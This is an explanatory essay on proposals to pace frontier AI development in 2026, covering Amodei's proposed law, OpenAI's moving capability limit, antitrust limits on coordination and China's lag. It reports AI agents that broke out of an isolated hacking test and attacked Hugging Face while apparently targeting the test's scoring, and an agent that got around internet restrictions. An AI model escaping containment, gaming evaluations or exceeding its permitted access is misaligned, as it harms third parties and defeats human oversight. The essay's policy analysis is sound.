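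OpenAI moved the other way that September, when it proposed that developers should have to produce a safety case before continuing frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The method suits a technology nobody fully understands, because the operator has to explain why the risk is low instead of completing a checklist. Its known weakness is that a safety case can start from the assumption that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An inquiry found that its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years.

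### Summer and autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computers. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own instead of just answering questions. The agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, the testing organisation, investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

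This resembles Wiener's monkey's paw, because machines told to do well on a test targeted the marking. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, which Amodei thought made the accident too easy to dismiss. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the accident had been its own, since Anthropic and others had had milder ones. His forecast is a guess, but the agents had already attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, which critics of such warnings used to call science fiction.

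Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told Axios (2026) that companies like his would have to slow their releases so that their controls could catch up. "We are just sailing in unknown waters," he said. Altman used the image to argue for slowing down, though writers have usually used it to urge people on, as Dante's Ulysses did.

Employees of the AI companies published a warning letter, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and his former employer OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September Amodei published the first of his essays on pacing. He said he had changed his mind because of the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI was now helping to build more AI. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with almost the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that the United States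 seek an understanding with China. He thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. Altman publicly agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing.

President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he has argued for milder rules on the grounds that China might catch up. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. Amodei welcomed it but said it was not enough, because a single company that broke its word could endanger everyone.

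That same month OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The company later complained of the "real competitive cost" of stopping while it could not tell whether its rivals were being as careful. Any firm that holds back alone has this problem, and both companies' November proposals try to address it.

### Anthropic's delay and its proposed law

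On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements of a possible federal law for frontier companies:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or to use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
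3. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones, except for safety work. An agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

The first element deals with the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, since rules that apply only at the point of sale would have come too late. The fifth puts the burden of proof on the developer. It is also the vaguest, because the essay proposes no values for the thresholds and leaves them to an agency, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out.

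Amodei wants the waiting period because he fears full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. He compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. If a company produced a new generation every six months and got nothing useful done during a 90-day wait, each generation would take nine months, and the company would lose about four months of progress a year. In practice it would lose less, because its staff could keep working with the previous model.

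Anthropic has begun with milder steps. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. It has also delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue during the delay, that dozens of engineers have moved to safety and security work and more than 100 will follow, and that the company has fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws. Amodei calls these steps experiments and says no incident caused the delay.

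Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. The company chose the original date, will choose the new one, and decides which research counts as safety work. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public eleven days before the essay, and had released two new models ten days before that. The same post supplies the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, and a company can be taken to court for lying in a prospectus.

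Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He would say that *p* in the formula for permission depends on how carefully people build the system, and that the right choices can make it very small. The first claim is surely correct. Thezvi complains that Amodei asserts the second without arguing for it, and never explains how he would find out if he were wrong. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Anthropic would again make that judgment itself.

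### OpenAI's moving limit

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new level of ability. The first test would be whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have improved.

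OpenAI argues that even a superintelligence that did what people intended might be so far beyond their understanding that they could no longer control it. This goes beyond the usual worry about machines with the wrong goals. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. In 2023, two of the people behind the proposal had thought that stopping the development of superintelligence would be too dangerous and difficult.

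To say when a model has reached a new level, OpenAI suggests a measure called perplexity, used alongside other tests. A language model reads a text one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then over *N* pieces its perplexity is

*P* = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that always assigns a probability of one in eight to the correct next piece of text has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were guessing at random among eight options. Lower perplexity is better, and OpenAI calls the measure its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

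A company can calculate perplexity cheaply, and it falls smoothly as models improve. But laboratories divide text into pieces differently and test on different texts, which makes their figures hard to compare, as Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who proposed the measure on 22 November, admits. Later training can also make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its perplexity. Perplexity is also an odd way to compare machines with people, because Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even quite small language models were already better than humans at guessing the next piece of text.

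Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, is too harsh in calling the whole proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, because a limit that moves only when someone has demonstrated better safeguards is still a limit. But the limit depends on who checks the demonstration, and OpenAI does not say who would. Altman describes the proposal as "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

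| Rule or proposal | Who must provide evidence | Before what | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissionless innovation, 2014 | Objectors | Any restriction | Lawmakers and courts |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Developers | Building more powerful systems | Outside experts |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2025 | Developers | No approval needed, but duties apply throughout | European Commission |
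| California's SB 53, 2025 | Developers, against their own plan | No approval needed | Mostly the developers, though the state can fine them |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Developers | Developing superintelligence | Scientists and the public |
| Amodei's proposed law, 2026 | Developers | Training, internal use or release of the riskiest models | Government agencies and licensed testers |
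| OpenAI's proposed standards, 2026 | Developers | Each new level of ability | Not stated |

### Too little or too much

Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), in the conservative *National Review*, says that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics want stricter limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligence permanently instead. Lifland thinks Amodei's essay is a step in the right direction but does not go far enough.

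Others suspect that Anthropic wants to write the rules for its own industry. Economists call this regulatory capture, and it is what Vance had in mind in Paris. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Critics had more to cite in October 2026, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. UA.News reports that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part about whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that companies usually shape regulation slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules openly and much of the public distrusts the industry.

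The details of the November plan are some evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants regulation to keep out competitors. Amodei wants to exempt small firms, let states pass stricter laws, and leave companies liable for negligence even if they follow every rule. A company trying to keep out competitors would normally ask for the opposite on all three. A waiting period would also hurt a leader more than a follower. But a start-up that reached the frontier would need auditors, evaluators and lawyers, which Anthropic already has. The law might well protect Anthropic a little, but aircraft safety rules also protect Boeing, and few people would abolish them for that reason.

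### Agreements between competitors

If the companies could agree to slow down together, none would fall behind the others, but in September Amodei admitted that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging". Since 1890 American law has forbidden competitors to agree to restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products looks much like such an agreement.

Two companies that sincerely feared a catastrophe could get into trouble under antitrust law for working together to prevent one. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of American engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The rule makes sense, since almost any cartel can find a safety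 argument.

A company can get round this by holding back on its own, as Anthropic did. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that binds them all. Or the government can supervise an agreement and shield those who join it, as it did in 2020 for companies that coordinated medical supplies during the pandemic. The last two need the government's help, which is one reason the companies are now appealing to Washington. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, as the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* mentions, and it may then be more receptive to the companies.

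### Who checks the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks the plan fails at this point. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An agency that can block training and extend a waiting period would have great power over companies and everyone who might benefit from their work. In Maheshwari and Nyholm's terms, it would dominate them if nobody could hold it to account.

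Recent events give this worry some basis. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, argues that it led to a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. Trump publicly rejects slowing AI down, but he may therefore have gained a way to do so out of public view. It is hard for companies to challenge rules they cannot read, or for citizens to object that those rules are too weak.

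This is an argument against secret rules more than against rules in general. A law could make the agency publish its thresholds, give reasons for each refusal, decide by a deadline and answer to a court. Drug regulators work under most of these conditions, though they still make some patients wait too long and expose others to drugs approved too quickly. Amodei's outline would be stronger if it included these conditions.

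### Whether China would overtake

People who object to slowing down AI development almost always cite China. An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, tries to estimate what would happen if AI development slowed. Epoch AI, a research group, has found that Chinese models trail the leading American ones by about seven months on average. The true gap may be about two months wider, because American companies often delay releasing their best models.

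Much of China's progress in AI depends on following closely behind others. Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. They also buy older training data cheaply and copy methods that others paid to discover. The article calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI, which by past experience should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation makes up about six and a half of those months. Without drafting, then, China would be 13 or 14 months behind.

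The article considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government limits what companies can use, such as computing power or AI that does research. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each of the four doublings is worth a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their computing power, they would lose about three months and still be ahead.

In the second, companies keep building models but wait longer before releasing them. If they held each one back for six more months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to copy, and the gap might stay the same or grow. But this would not slow AI progress inside the companies, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running, so it would do little about recursive self-improvement.

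The article acknowledges that the evidence for these figures is thin, and two of its findings weaken them further. American companies have recently made distillation harder. Anthropic says early signs suggest its safeguards have reduced the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that holds up, China is already losing much of the benefit of drafting, and holding back releases would have less effect. China also seems closest in writing software, the skill that matters most for building the next model. Anthropic has accused Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, of conducting 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models in a campaign focused on software engineering and long tasks.

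The estimates do undermine the common assumption that China would carry on at the same speed whatever the Americans did. They support the case for Amodei's kind of slowdown much better than Lifland's. If the waiting period did slow American progress by four months a year, China would need well over a year and a half to close a gap of seven months, even without slowing down itself, and probably longer because it would have less to copy. That would cover most of the year or two that Amodei asks for, but far less than the many years that Lifland thinks are needed.
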